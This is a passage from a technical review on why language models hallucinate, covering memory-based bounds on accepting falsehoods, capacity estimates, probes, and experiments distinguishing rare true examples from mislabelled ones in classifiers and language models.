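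The shared score depends on $q$, which the memory determines, and on how heavily training counts errors on facts compared with errors on falsehoods. If the average error on facts and the average error on falsehoods count equally, and $q$ is 1 in 256, the best shared score is 0.996. If every claim counts equally and there are 1,000 falsehoods for each fact, the best shared score with the same $q$ is only 0.20, because about four in five of the claims with that score are false. Some falsehoods score as high as the facts in both cases, but the score is high enough to call the model confident only in the first.

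### Ten thousand facts

Suppose a model has to store 10,000 facts and reject 10 million false claims. With 8 bits of memory per fact, about 39,000 falsehoods get the same score as the facts.

| Bits per fact | Share of falsehoods scored like facts | Out of 10 million | Out of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 625,000 | 625 million |
| 8 | 0.39% | 39,000 | 39 million |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 150 | 150,000 |

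These figures come from the formula for very sparse facts, which isn't quite exact for 10 million claims. The best possible model with 8 bits per fact would accept about 34,000 falsehoods rather than 39,000. With 16 bits, it would make no errors rather than 150, because a complete record of which 10,000 claims are true takes only 11.4 bits per fact. The figure of 150 holds for filters based on hashing, whose memory doesn't depend on the number of possible claims. With 10 billion false claims, a complete record takes 21.4 bits per fact, and even an ideal model with 16 bits would mistake roughly 150,000 falsehoods for facts.

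The number of possible claims depends on what users can ask. If they ask only for the birthdays of people the model has read about, each question has 365 possible answers, and 8.5 bits per person are enough to store the right one. If they can also ask about anyone else, including people who don't exist, the model has to reject a practically unlimited number of claims.

A model that rarely mistakes a single false claim for a fact can still give false answers to many questions. Suppose a user asks about an unknown person, and there are 100 plausible answers, all false. The model gives the answer with the highest score, or "I don't know" if all the scores are 0. If each answer independently has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring like a fact, at least one will do so for 32% of such questions, and the model will give a false answer with the same confidence as a fact.

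Such an answer fits neither of the two kinds of hallucination that Cheang and colleagues distinguish. In the idealized model, the falsehoods that pass are a random selection, so they don't need a strong association with the subject, as Chicago has with Obama. The model also isn't guessing in the ordinary sense, because it gives the claim the same score as a fact from its training data. In real networks, the selection is unlikely to be random. Similar claims produce similar hidden states, so the falsehoods that pass probably resemble stored facts more than they would by chance.

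### Thresholds and refusals

A threshold can't separate these falsehoods from the facts, because both have the score $x^*$. A threshold below $x^*$ accepts every fact along with the whole share $q$ of falsehoods, and one above $x^*$ rejects them all. More elaborate procedures fail for the same reason if their only input is the score.

Guo and Li prove a second result that doesn't assume the model uses its memory well. It covers any rule that ends in a yes or no, whether the rule relies on a probability or on a long chain of checks by the same model. If the rule rejects a share $a$ of facts and accepts a share $b$ of falsehoods, then for sparse facts

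$$\text{bits per fact} \;\ge\; (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

$a$ corresponds to a detector's false alarm rate. With 8 bits per fact, a rule that accepts every fact must accept at least 1 falsehood in 256. The minimum falls to about 1 in 680 if the rule is allowed to reject a tenth of the facts, and to about 1 in 260,000 if it is allowed to reject half. Xu and colleagues derive the same trade-off for any threshold.

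Storing half as many facts, with more bits for each, seems to let a model accept far fewer falsehoods, but the model has to do this during training. A user who discards half of a finished model's accepted claims at random loses half the facts and removes only half the falsehoods. If the model scores all its facts alike, the user has no better way to choose which claims to discard.

Never accepting a falsehood would take unlimited memory in the sparse limit, unless the model rejected everything. Guo and Li point out that this rules out a "reverse Bloom filter", one that sometimes misses a member but never accepts an outsider. A cautious model that knows only a few things and is always right about them needs more memory than one that sometimes accepts a falsehood, because it has to exclude every one of an enormous number of falsehoods.

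### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

The theorem describes the best possible use of memory, but ordinary training might not find it. To check, Guo and Li trained three two-layer transformers from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters (trainable weights). Guo and Li trained them with log-loss, using all the true strings and an equal number of freshly drawn false ones at every step. After 30,000 passes through the true strings, they compared the models' scores for those strings with their scores for up to 200,000 false ones.

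Most false strings scored near 0, but a visible group scored as high as the true ones. The model with one parameter per fact stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, and the KL divergence between its score distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the penalties it achieved. The match with theory wasn't perfect, because when training counted errors on facts less heavily, the scores of both true and false strings spread out instead of gathering at one point. Counting errors on facts more heavily made the model recall more facts but also accept many more false strings, and it stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore advise putting more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods during training.

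The divergence was further above the minimum when facts were less sparse. When 0.3% of the possible strings were true, it was 12% or 20% above, depending on how heavily errors on facts counted. When 30% were true, it was 40% or 45% above, though a group of false strings still received high scores.

A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers froze its weights and used a technique called LoRA to train a small add-on of either about 104,000 or 209,000 parameters. In one task, the model had to recognize 10,000 random 13-digit ID numbers. In the other, it had to recognize 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had genuine prefixes and correct check digits, so the model couldn't reject them based on their format.

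Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Results for ISBNs and random numbers fell in the same range. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between errors and memory, presumably because nothing Qwen had learned about language helped it identify which of two well-formed numbers belonged to a book. A group of false numbers again had high scores, although the score distributions matched the predictions less closely than in the first experiment.

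These models had much less memory per fact than the one in the 10,000-fact example. In one of the ISBN runs, the scores carried about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an ideal model with that much memory would give about 9% of false numbers the same score as the facts. In one of the runs with random strings, the theoretical minimum was 1.6 bits per fact, at which an ideal model would give about a third of all falsehoods the same score as the facts. The experiments therefore confirm the pattern when memory is very short, but don't show whether it persists at 8 or 16 bits per fact.

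The models were also trained in an unusual way, on millions of false claims labeled as false, and learned to score each claim for truth. An ordinary language model learns to predict text, where few falsehoods are labeled, and the probability it gives a sentence depends on wording and style as well as truth. The yes-or-no bound still applies to any verdict extracted from such a model. But the prediction that facts and falsehoods share a single score doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that training minimized log-loss on true and false claims.

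### How much memory a real model has for facts

How often a real model makes such errors depends on how many bits it has for each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify, and all of a person's attributes together took about 47. Allen-Zhu and Li counted how many of these bits the models could reproduce and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter across networks of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

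Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Adding junk text until it made up seven-eighths of the training data cut the useful knowledge stored at 100 exposures to about a twentieth, though it only halved it when a special token marked the useful text. A fact that appears on one web page gets far fewer than 100 exposures, so the 2-bit figure is a poor guide to how well models store rare facts.

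Other estimates of capacity differ, partly because they measure different things. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models on data that included random sequences with no pattern to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with another family of transformers and random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

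However much capacity a model has, isolated facts get only what is left over from other uses. Guo and Li argue that grammar and general rules come first because they improve predictions across far more text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares training to packing a knapsack, with each unit of capacity going wherever it reduces the training penalty most. When a model trains on a mixture of web text and a collection of facts, this can make learning the facts all-or-nothing. Below a certain share of the mixture, or a certain model size, using capacity for the facts reduces the penalty less than using it elsewhere. Guo and Li cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles in which the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters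 got almost all of them wrong. Both models produced fluent, false profiles rather than giving no answer.

Small models that train for a long time run out of room. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, after which it couldn't learn new material without getting worse at the old. It is less clear that the largest models are short of space. Li cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion.

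High rates of storage don't contradict the theorem, which predicts that a model short of memory will store all the facts but also treat some falsehoods as facts. Testing that prediction on a large model would require measuring how many false claims score as high as the true ones. Calderon and colleagues' storage tests measured only whether models could produce the true answers. Still, a model passed only if most of its responses were right, and it would often fail if several wrong answers scored as high as the right one. So the strongest models don't seem seriously short of memory for Wikipedia facts when given the original passage as a cue. This is weak evidence about material much rarer than Wikipedia.

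### What a probe, a label or a second source can add

A probe classifies a claim using hidden states, which the model computes from its weights and the claim's text. The probe's output therefore can't contain more information about the facts than the weights do, so the yes-or-no bound applies to probes as well as scores. The result about identical scores covers only methods that use the score alone. If the weights hold information that the score doesn't reflect, a probe may be able to separate a fact from a falsehood with the same score.

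A model that used its memory perfectly would leave no such information for a probe to use, so the probe couldn't improve on the score. Real models seem to fall well short of this. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A linear probe did better than every method based on output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

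*LUMOS* (2026) describes this gap between hidden states and outputs as a consistent finding of research with probes, but adds that such studies rarely check what the model saw in training. This makes it hard to know whether the gap is larger for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it is, because Gemini-3-Pro had stored most rare facts but often failed to recall them. Xu and colleagues' version of the bound allows for such cases because it depends on how much information the scores carry, which can be low for reasons other than a small memory. A probe has something to find if the cause is poor recall, but not if the model never had the memory to tell a fact from a falsehood.

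Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions that were separate from the test questions. Labels from separate questions can help a probe learn where in the hidden state to look, but they don't show whether an unrelated isolated fact is true. If the labels cover the facts being tested, the probe can memorize the answers, and its success then isn't evidence of what the model has stored.

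Checking against a document works for the same reason. The document is memory outside the model, so the limit on the weights no longer applies. A second model also adds memory. If two models each accept 1 falsehood in 256 and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 in 65,536, the same as a single model with twice the memory. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap more than this. Asking the same model again adds no memory, although it may bring out information that a single answer didn't express.

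### Why the theorem doesn't single out rare facts

In Guo and Li's model, all facts are equally likely to be true at the outset, appear equally often in training and count equally in the penalty, so the best solution gives them all the same score. The theorem predicts that some falsehoods will look exactly like truths, which could make a detector miss errors. It gives no reason to expect rare truths to look more suspicious than common ones and set off false alarms.

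Common and rare facts score differently if the model has more memory for each fact in one group than in the other. Guo and Li don't analyze this case, but their formula suggests what would happen if the model could tell which group a claim belonged to, for instance from how well known its subject is. Suppose the model has 16 bits for each common fact and 4 bits for each rare one, and that within each group, training gives equal weight to the average penalty on facts and the average penalty on falsehoods. The common facts would all score above 0.9999, and so would 1 in 65,536 falsehoods about well-known subjects. The rare facts would score 0.94, as would 1 in 16 falsehoods about obscure subjects.

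A detector that flagged every score below 0.95 would then catch all the false claims about obscure subjects, but its false alarm rate would be 100% for rare facts and 0% for common ones. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging the rare facts would also miss the falsehoods with the same score. Separating the two would require information beyond the score, and the model's hidden states wouldn't contain any if the model had used its 4 bits per fact perfectly.

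## Experiments on classifiers: rare examples against mislabelled ones

Besides a model's score for a claim, signals from training might separate rare truths from falsehoods, such as how late a network learns an example and how quickly it forgets it. Researchers have tested these signals mainly on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. Nobody knows which of the billions of statements in a language model's training data are false, but with pictures an experimenter can plant the wrong labels and choose which examples are rare. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use small networks, though two studies from 2026 report similar confusion between difficult examples and wrong ones.

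### What memorized images are worth

To estimate memorization scores, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and another 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or higher. Deleting these and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number of images at random. The images that a memorization-based detector would flag therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though some of them had wrong labels.

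They also measured how much individual training images helped, by comparing a network's accuracy on one test image with and without a given training image. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In CIFAR-100, deleting the training images in such pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

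Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the collections. The strongest influences were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But such pairs made up less than a fifth of the total, and most of the others showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs, as one would expect from Feldman's theorem. Feldman and Zhang didn't plant any wrong labels and identified the mixture of atypical and mislabelled images by eye, so their experiment can't provide a false alarm rate.

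To save computation, they tried retraining only the final layer on random subsets of CIFAR-100, using hidden states from a network trained on the whole dataset. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already memorized the images and moved their hidden states close to those of other images in the same class. If the same happens with wrong labels, the hidden state of a horse labelled "donkey" would be close to those of real donkeys, and a probe reading those late hidden states would have little information for detecting the error.

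### Altered copies, and agreement with the label

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. They defined "atypical" in two ways. In one version, each typical image appeared twice and each atypical image once. In the other, the atypical images were those least consistent with the rest of the collection, according to scores from an earlier study.

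After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they ranked the images by the probability that the network gave to the assigned label. Atypical and mislabelled images both ranked near the bottom, and the two groups overlapped more as training went on. By the end, the ranking could not be used to tell an atypical horse from a horse labelled "donkey".

D'souza and colleagues then trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, a standard technique called data augmentation. The atypical images rose in the ranking, while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom until late in training, when the network began to memorize them. The groups separated best when, after the third epoch, the researchers altered only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities. Training on a mirrored picture of an unusual horse makes its label easier to learn because the picture still shares features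 with other horses, whereas a horse labelled "donkey" conflicts with all the other horses even when mirrored.

Altering only the uncertain images also raised test accuracy on the version of CIFAR-10 with repeated images, from 60.7% with no alterations to 83.1%. Altering every image gave 67.7%. On CIFAR-100, altering every image worked better, with 54.3% accuracy against 48.8% for altering only the uncertain ones.

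The "rare" images in the repeated-image version were a random sample of ordinary pictures, though, and each CIFAR-10 class still had about 2,500 different, correctly labelled images, so the rare ones weren't isolated. The researchers also showed the separation only in plots of the rankings, so it isn't clear how many atypical images a detector based on it would flag.

Medical images produce the same confusion with a different signal. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible labels. It is high when the network is unsure. A mole mislabelled as melanoma and a difficult but correctly labelled mole had almost identical entropy curves throughout training. To separate such cases, the researchers gave each epoch's entropy $H_t$ a sign and added up the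 results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t s_t H_t, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the network's prediction matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

A difficult image with the right label may start with negative terms, but they turn positive as the network learns from similar images. A mislabelled image mostly keeps its negative terms. When 10% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were ones a classifier would typically make, adding the sign of the terms raised the detector's F1 score from 35% to 48% for skin lesions and from 52% to 73% for prostate tissue. F1 combines the share of wrong labels that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. For example, a detector with an F1 of 48% could catch 48% of the wrong labels, with 52% of its flags falling on correct labels.

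### Which examples a network forgets first

A network's behavior after it has learned an example can also be informative. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divide a training set at random into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it reproduces every label, right or wrong. Then they continue training the same network on the second half alone, and after each epoch they test it again on the first half. The forgetting time of example $i$ is the first epoch from which the network no longer gives its original label $y_i$:

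$$\text{forgetting time}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the network's prediction after $t$ epochs on the second half.

With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, forgetting time detected them with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the time the network took to learn each example. But some other signals from the first stage did about as well as forgetting time. The network's total confidence in the label over that stage reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the number of epochs in which the network was right scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for forgetting time. Combining learning and forgetting times gave the best results on both datasets. All of these figures compare wrong labels with correct labels in general, most of which belong to common examples.

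Maini and colleagues tested rare examples separately. They grouped the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broad classes, each containing five kinds. Trees, for example, included maple and oak. In each broad class, they kept all 500 images of one kind, and 250, 125, 64 and 32 of the others. The network learned the smaller groups later but forgot them at nearly the same time as the larger ones. In artificial data that included groups with only a few members, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and members of these rare groups slowly, and it didn't forget difficult examples from common groups at all.

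A proof for a simple linear classifier explains the difference. A mislabelled example from a common group shares features with many correctly labelled examples in the second half, so learning those also moves the classifier toward the correct label for the mislabelled one. A rare example shares no features with anything in the second half, so further training affects its prediction only through random noise. If training continued forever, the classifier would get the rare example right only about half the time.

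This explanation assumes that the mislabelled example belongs to a common group. When Maini and colleagues mislabelled examples from rare groups in their artificial data, the network forgot them about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples. Most of those predictions didn't change during the experiment.

As a made-up example, suppose that after the first half of training, the network scores each assigned label 100 points above the next-highest label. Each similar example in the second half with a different label reduces this margin by 0.2 points per epoch. The rare kind of horse looks so unusual that pictures of ordinary horses don't affect its margin.

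| Example in the first half | Similar examples that contradict it | Epochs until forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Common kind of horse, labelled "donkey" | 250 | 2 |
| Rare kind of horse, labelled "donkey" | 1 | 500 |
| Rare kind of horse, labelled "donkey" | 0 | Only by chance |
| Rare kind of horse, labelled "horse" | 0 | Only by chance |

If the second stage lasts 100 epochs, forgetting time identifies only the common horse. (In a real network, the pull toward the correct label also weakens as the network fits the second half, which makes the rare cases slower still.)

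A network can also forget correct labels quickly. When Maini and colleagues trained one to distinguish horses from airplanes, the pictures it forgot first included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. The network had apparently been relying on the background, and the correct labels on these pictures contradicted that misleading pattern, which the second half of the data reinforced. Early forgetting therefore indicates that an example conflicts with the rest of the data, usually because it is mislabelled but sometimes because it is a true exception.

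The method also depends on the size of the training steps. With very small steps, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting any of the first, and with very large steps it can forget almost everything. At reasonable settings, deleting the examples the network forgot first improved test accuracy when the data contained wrong labels. When no wrong labels had been added, deleting those examples did less damage than deleting examples at random. Deleting the examples the network learned last did more damage than random deletion, which is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's result for high memorization scores.

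### Whether the two kinds use different neurons

Some memorization-based detectors look for weights that a network uses for memorized examples and little else. They can avoid flagging rare truths only if the network stores those truths differently from errors. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for where image classifiers store memorized labels. Earlier work had suggested the last few layers. To test this, they reset one layer of a trained network to its starting values, then retrained that layer using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining had left those images out. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the errors.

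Tests on individual neurons showed a clearer difference. For 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled images from CIFAR-10, the researchers switched off neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered most to the prediction, until the prediction changed. (In most layers, a "neuron" here was a whole channel, the set of values the network computes with one filter.) On average, this took 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Using this number to detect wrong labels gave an AUROC of 0.89. The important neurons were spread over similar layers in both groups.

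Most of the correctly labelled images were typical, so the gap between 5.1 and 15.7 neurons may reflect memorization more than error. The researchers repeated only the layer experiments on atypical images, and the results resembled those for mislabelled images. The atypical images were a small part of the data but had about as much influence on the weights as all the typical ones, and their memorization wasn't confined to a single layer. The researchers didn't count the neurons for atypical images, which would have been the most direct test of whether rare and mislabelled examples differ.

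Another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence. They modified training so that some neurons were always active, while others were active only for particular examples. After training, they switched off the second kind. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the network's accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and its accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. With 50,000 training images, the network lost about 4,800 wrong labels and 4,100 correct ones, so about 46% of the labels it lost were correct.

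Most of the lost images with supposedly correct labels turned out to be exceptional, ambiguous or themselves mislabelled. CIFAR-10's own errors probably account for only a few hundred of them, if its training set has about the same error rate as its test set, roughly 0.8%. With one label in ten wrong, removing the memorized labels still raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%, but a user who needed the exceptional images would have lost them.

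### Cleaning data without losing rare examples

People who clean training data also have to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. In their survey of memorization research, Li and colleagues criticize current methods for treating atypical examples and noise as one problem, although a model needs to learn the first and ignore the second. *LEMoN* (2024) presents a detector that finds suspicious labels by comparing pictures and captions with similar ones, but warns that the detector may flag legitimate examples of rare concepts, under-represented languages or minority groups. The paper recommends sending flagged items to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

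A majority vote over similar examples doesn't solve the problem when there are few such examples. Suppose a picture could belong to either of two classes, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong about 2% of the time with nine labels, 10% with three and 20% with one. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that cleaning methods are likely to fail on rare examples for this reason, and that dropping those examples makes a model less accurate on new data. It suggests collecting several more labels for each rare example, which adds information about the example that no further analysis of the network can provide.

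Persistent difficulty is sometimes good evidence of a wrong label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people had labelled again from scratch. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Of those that the new annotations could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but contained several objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

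The benefit depended on an extremely strict test. A single classifier got a quarter of the images wrong, and 72% of those images had correct labels. Ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label worked about as well as requiring all 66 to fail, as long as Guo flagged equally few images. So a detector's flags can be mostly accurate if it flags very few examples and the data contain many errors. The classifiers also hadn't trained on these images but had seen many others from the same classes. They could therefore recognize most of the correctly labelled images from general patterns, but an isolated fact has no such pattern.

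### From image labels to facts

The closest counterpart of a wrong label is a false statement in a language model's training data. If the only web page about the first Hackergame gives the year as 2011, nothing else contradicts the error, just as in Maini and colleagues' rare groups. Rewording the page, the nearest equivalent of flipping a picture, would only produce more pages with the wrong year. The memorization score, learning time and forgetting time would probably be much the same whether the page gave 2011 or the correct year, 2014. If another page placed the fifth annual contest in 2018, 2011 could be harder to learn for a model that connected the two pages, but then the fact would no longer be isolated.

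Errors that conflict with a general pattern should be easier to detect in text. Maini, Garg and colleagues also applied their forgetting method to film reviews, using an early language model called BERT. The ten reviews they list among the first to be forgotten were all mislabelled. One of them, "Lacks depth", was labelled positive, which conflicts with the pattern of criticism that a model can learn from thousands of other reviews.

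The classifiers also trained on the same images dozens of times, and most experiments continued until the network fitted nearly every label. A language model may train on an obscure page only once and retain much less of it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements suggest, so the contrast between memorized and unmemorized examples may be weaker than in these small networks.

Several of the best signals also rely on a label from outside the network. The sign in Li, Zheng and colleagues' score, for instance, shows whether the network's prediction conflicts with an annotator's label. Such signals could be used with a language model to check text written by someone else, but when the model answers a question itself, there is no separate label to compare with its prediction.

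Many hallucinations have no counterpart in the classifier experiments. A model that guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland isn't reproducing a statement it was trained on, so the guess has no learning time or forgetting time. The experiments suggest that a stored rare truth can be very hard to distinguish from a stored error when the rest of the data gives no evidence about either. They don't show whether a stored rare truth looks different from a guess, and testing that requires experiments on language models.

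## Experiments that train or edit language models with known truths and falsehoods

Researchers have no list of the facts and falsehoods a language model has learned, but they can work around this by changing the model themselves. Some delete weights and see which abilities disappear. Others train a model on statements they know to be true or false, then check whether its answers or hidden states differ between the two.

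### Removing the weights used for memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to find and delete the weights that a language model uses to recite memorized text. They identified these weights by loss curvature. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize. If someone moves a trained model's weights a small distance $\delta$ in some direction, the loss on a piece of text rises by roughly

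$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is high, even a small change spoils the model's predictions. If it is low, the change hardly matters.

For a single memorized passage, the curvature is very high in a few directions, because reciting the passage depends on exact values of certain weights. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages. Each has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the directions specific to the others. All of them also rely on grammar, with a curvature of 5 in one shared direction. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 5 in the shared direction but only 0.1 in each passage's own direction. The weights that matter most to one memorized passage therefore look unimportant on average.

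This allowed Merullo and colleagues to look for memorization without knowing which passages the model had memorized. Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, it is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A$$

$A$ describes how the numbers entering the matrix $W$ vary together, and $G$ does the same for the error signals passed back through it in training. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of $A$ by every entry of $G$. The result splits $W$ into components, each with its own average curvature.

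The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They averaged the curvature over about 20 million tokens, then deleted the flattest components from the feed-forward parts of layers 23 to 25, keeping enough of the rest to preserve 60% of the total curvature.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
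| Completing memorized quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same trivia test with a source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Across the wider set of tests, the edited model kept 74% to 86% of its accuracy when recalling facts from memory, but 93% to 99% when the question came with a source text. Arithmetic declined more than recall. In one problem, the model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a broad exam, its accuracy fell from 34.5% to 30.1% in health and from 18.8% to 17.5% in law, while computer science stayed at about 26%.

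The loss of facts was uneven. Accuracy on each country's largest city changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to how often the facts appear in training data, but they ranked frequency only approximately, by type of fact rather than by individual fact, using an indirect measure from an older model with different training data. Chief executives also change more often than largest cities do, which could make them harder to learn regardless of frequency.

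A memorization-based detector that flagged answers for relying on low-curvature weights would flag many correct facts and sums, and perhaps the rarest facts most of all. It is less clear whether it would flag false answers, because Merullo and colleagues didn't test which weights those depend on. A guess about an unknown person's birthplace may draw mainly on general patterns, such as which cities are large. If so, the edit would remove facts but leave the guess unchanged, and reliance on low-curvature weights would suggest that an answer is true. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that corrupting hidden states disturbs recalled facts more than guesses.

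The method removes memorized errors as well as memorized facts. When Merullo and colleagues made a similar edit to an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the share of those wrong labels that the classifier reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

A lower score after an edit doesn't prove that the edit erased the facts. Merullo and colleagues expect some memorized text to resurface with further training. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives an example from pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The original model correctly dated the discovery of the Azores to around 1427, while the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which the researchers counted as wrong. Yet the first token of the original answer still ranked third among the pruned model's candidates, and the pruned model chose the original answer from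 a multiple-choice list. Some facts that OLMo-2 could no longer produce may have survived in the same way.

Pruning studies also differ on whether rare knowledge is more fragile. In medical image classifiers, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare diseases than for common ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found nearly the opposite for features, which are patterns in hidden states identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. In language models, the most rarely active features survived pruning best, and in 11 of 17 conditions the ranking by survival was the exact reverse of the ranking by how often features were active. But a rarely active feature isn't the same as a rare fact. A feature might respond to legal citations in general, so its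 survival wouldn't show that the model still knew any particular case.

### Training on contradictory answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied which of two conflicting answers a model comes to prefer. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so repetition or style couldn't explain a preference for the correct answer. In one collection the errors were random, and in another every error in a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule.

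The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one, which favors the correct solution whenever errors can vary. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong and that a problem can go wrong in ten ways, but not which error goes with which problem. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model gives wrong solutions just as much probability overall. Krestnikov therefore adds up every error that the generator could have produced:

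$$\text{share} = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_k}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ wrong ones. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. Counting only the wrong solution that had appeared in training raises this to 77.6%, and the correct solution ranked higher of the two 87.4% of the time. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer scored below 50%, at least partly because they spread probability over solutions they had never seen. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared, leaving shares of 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov draws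 no conclusion from the remaining shortfall, but these models clearly didn't favor the correct solution.

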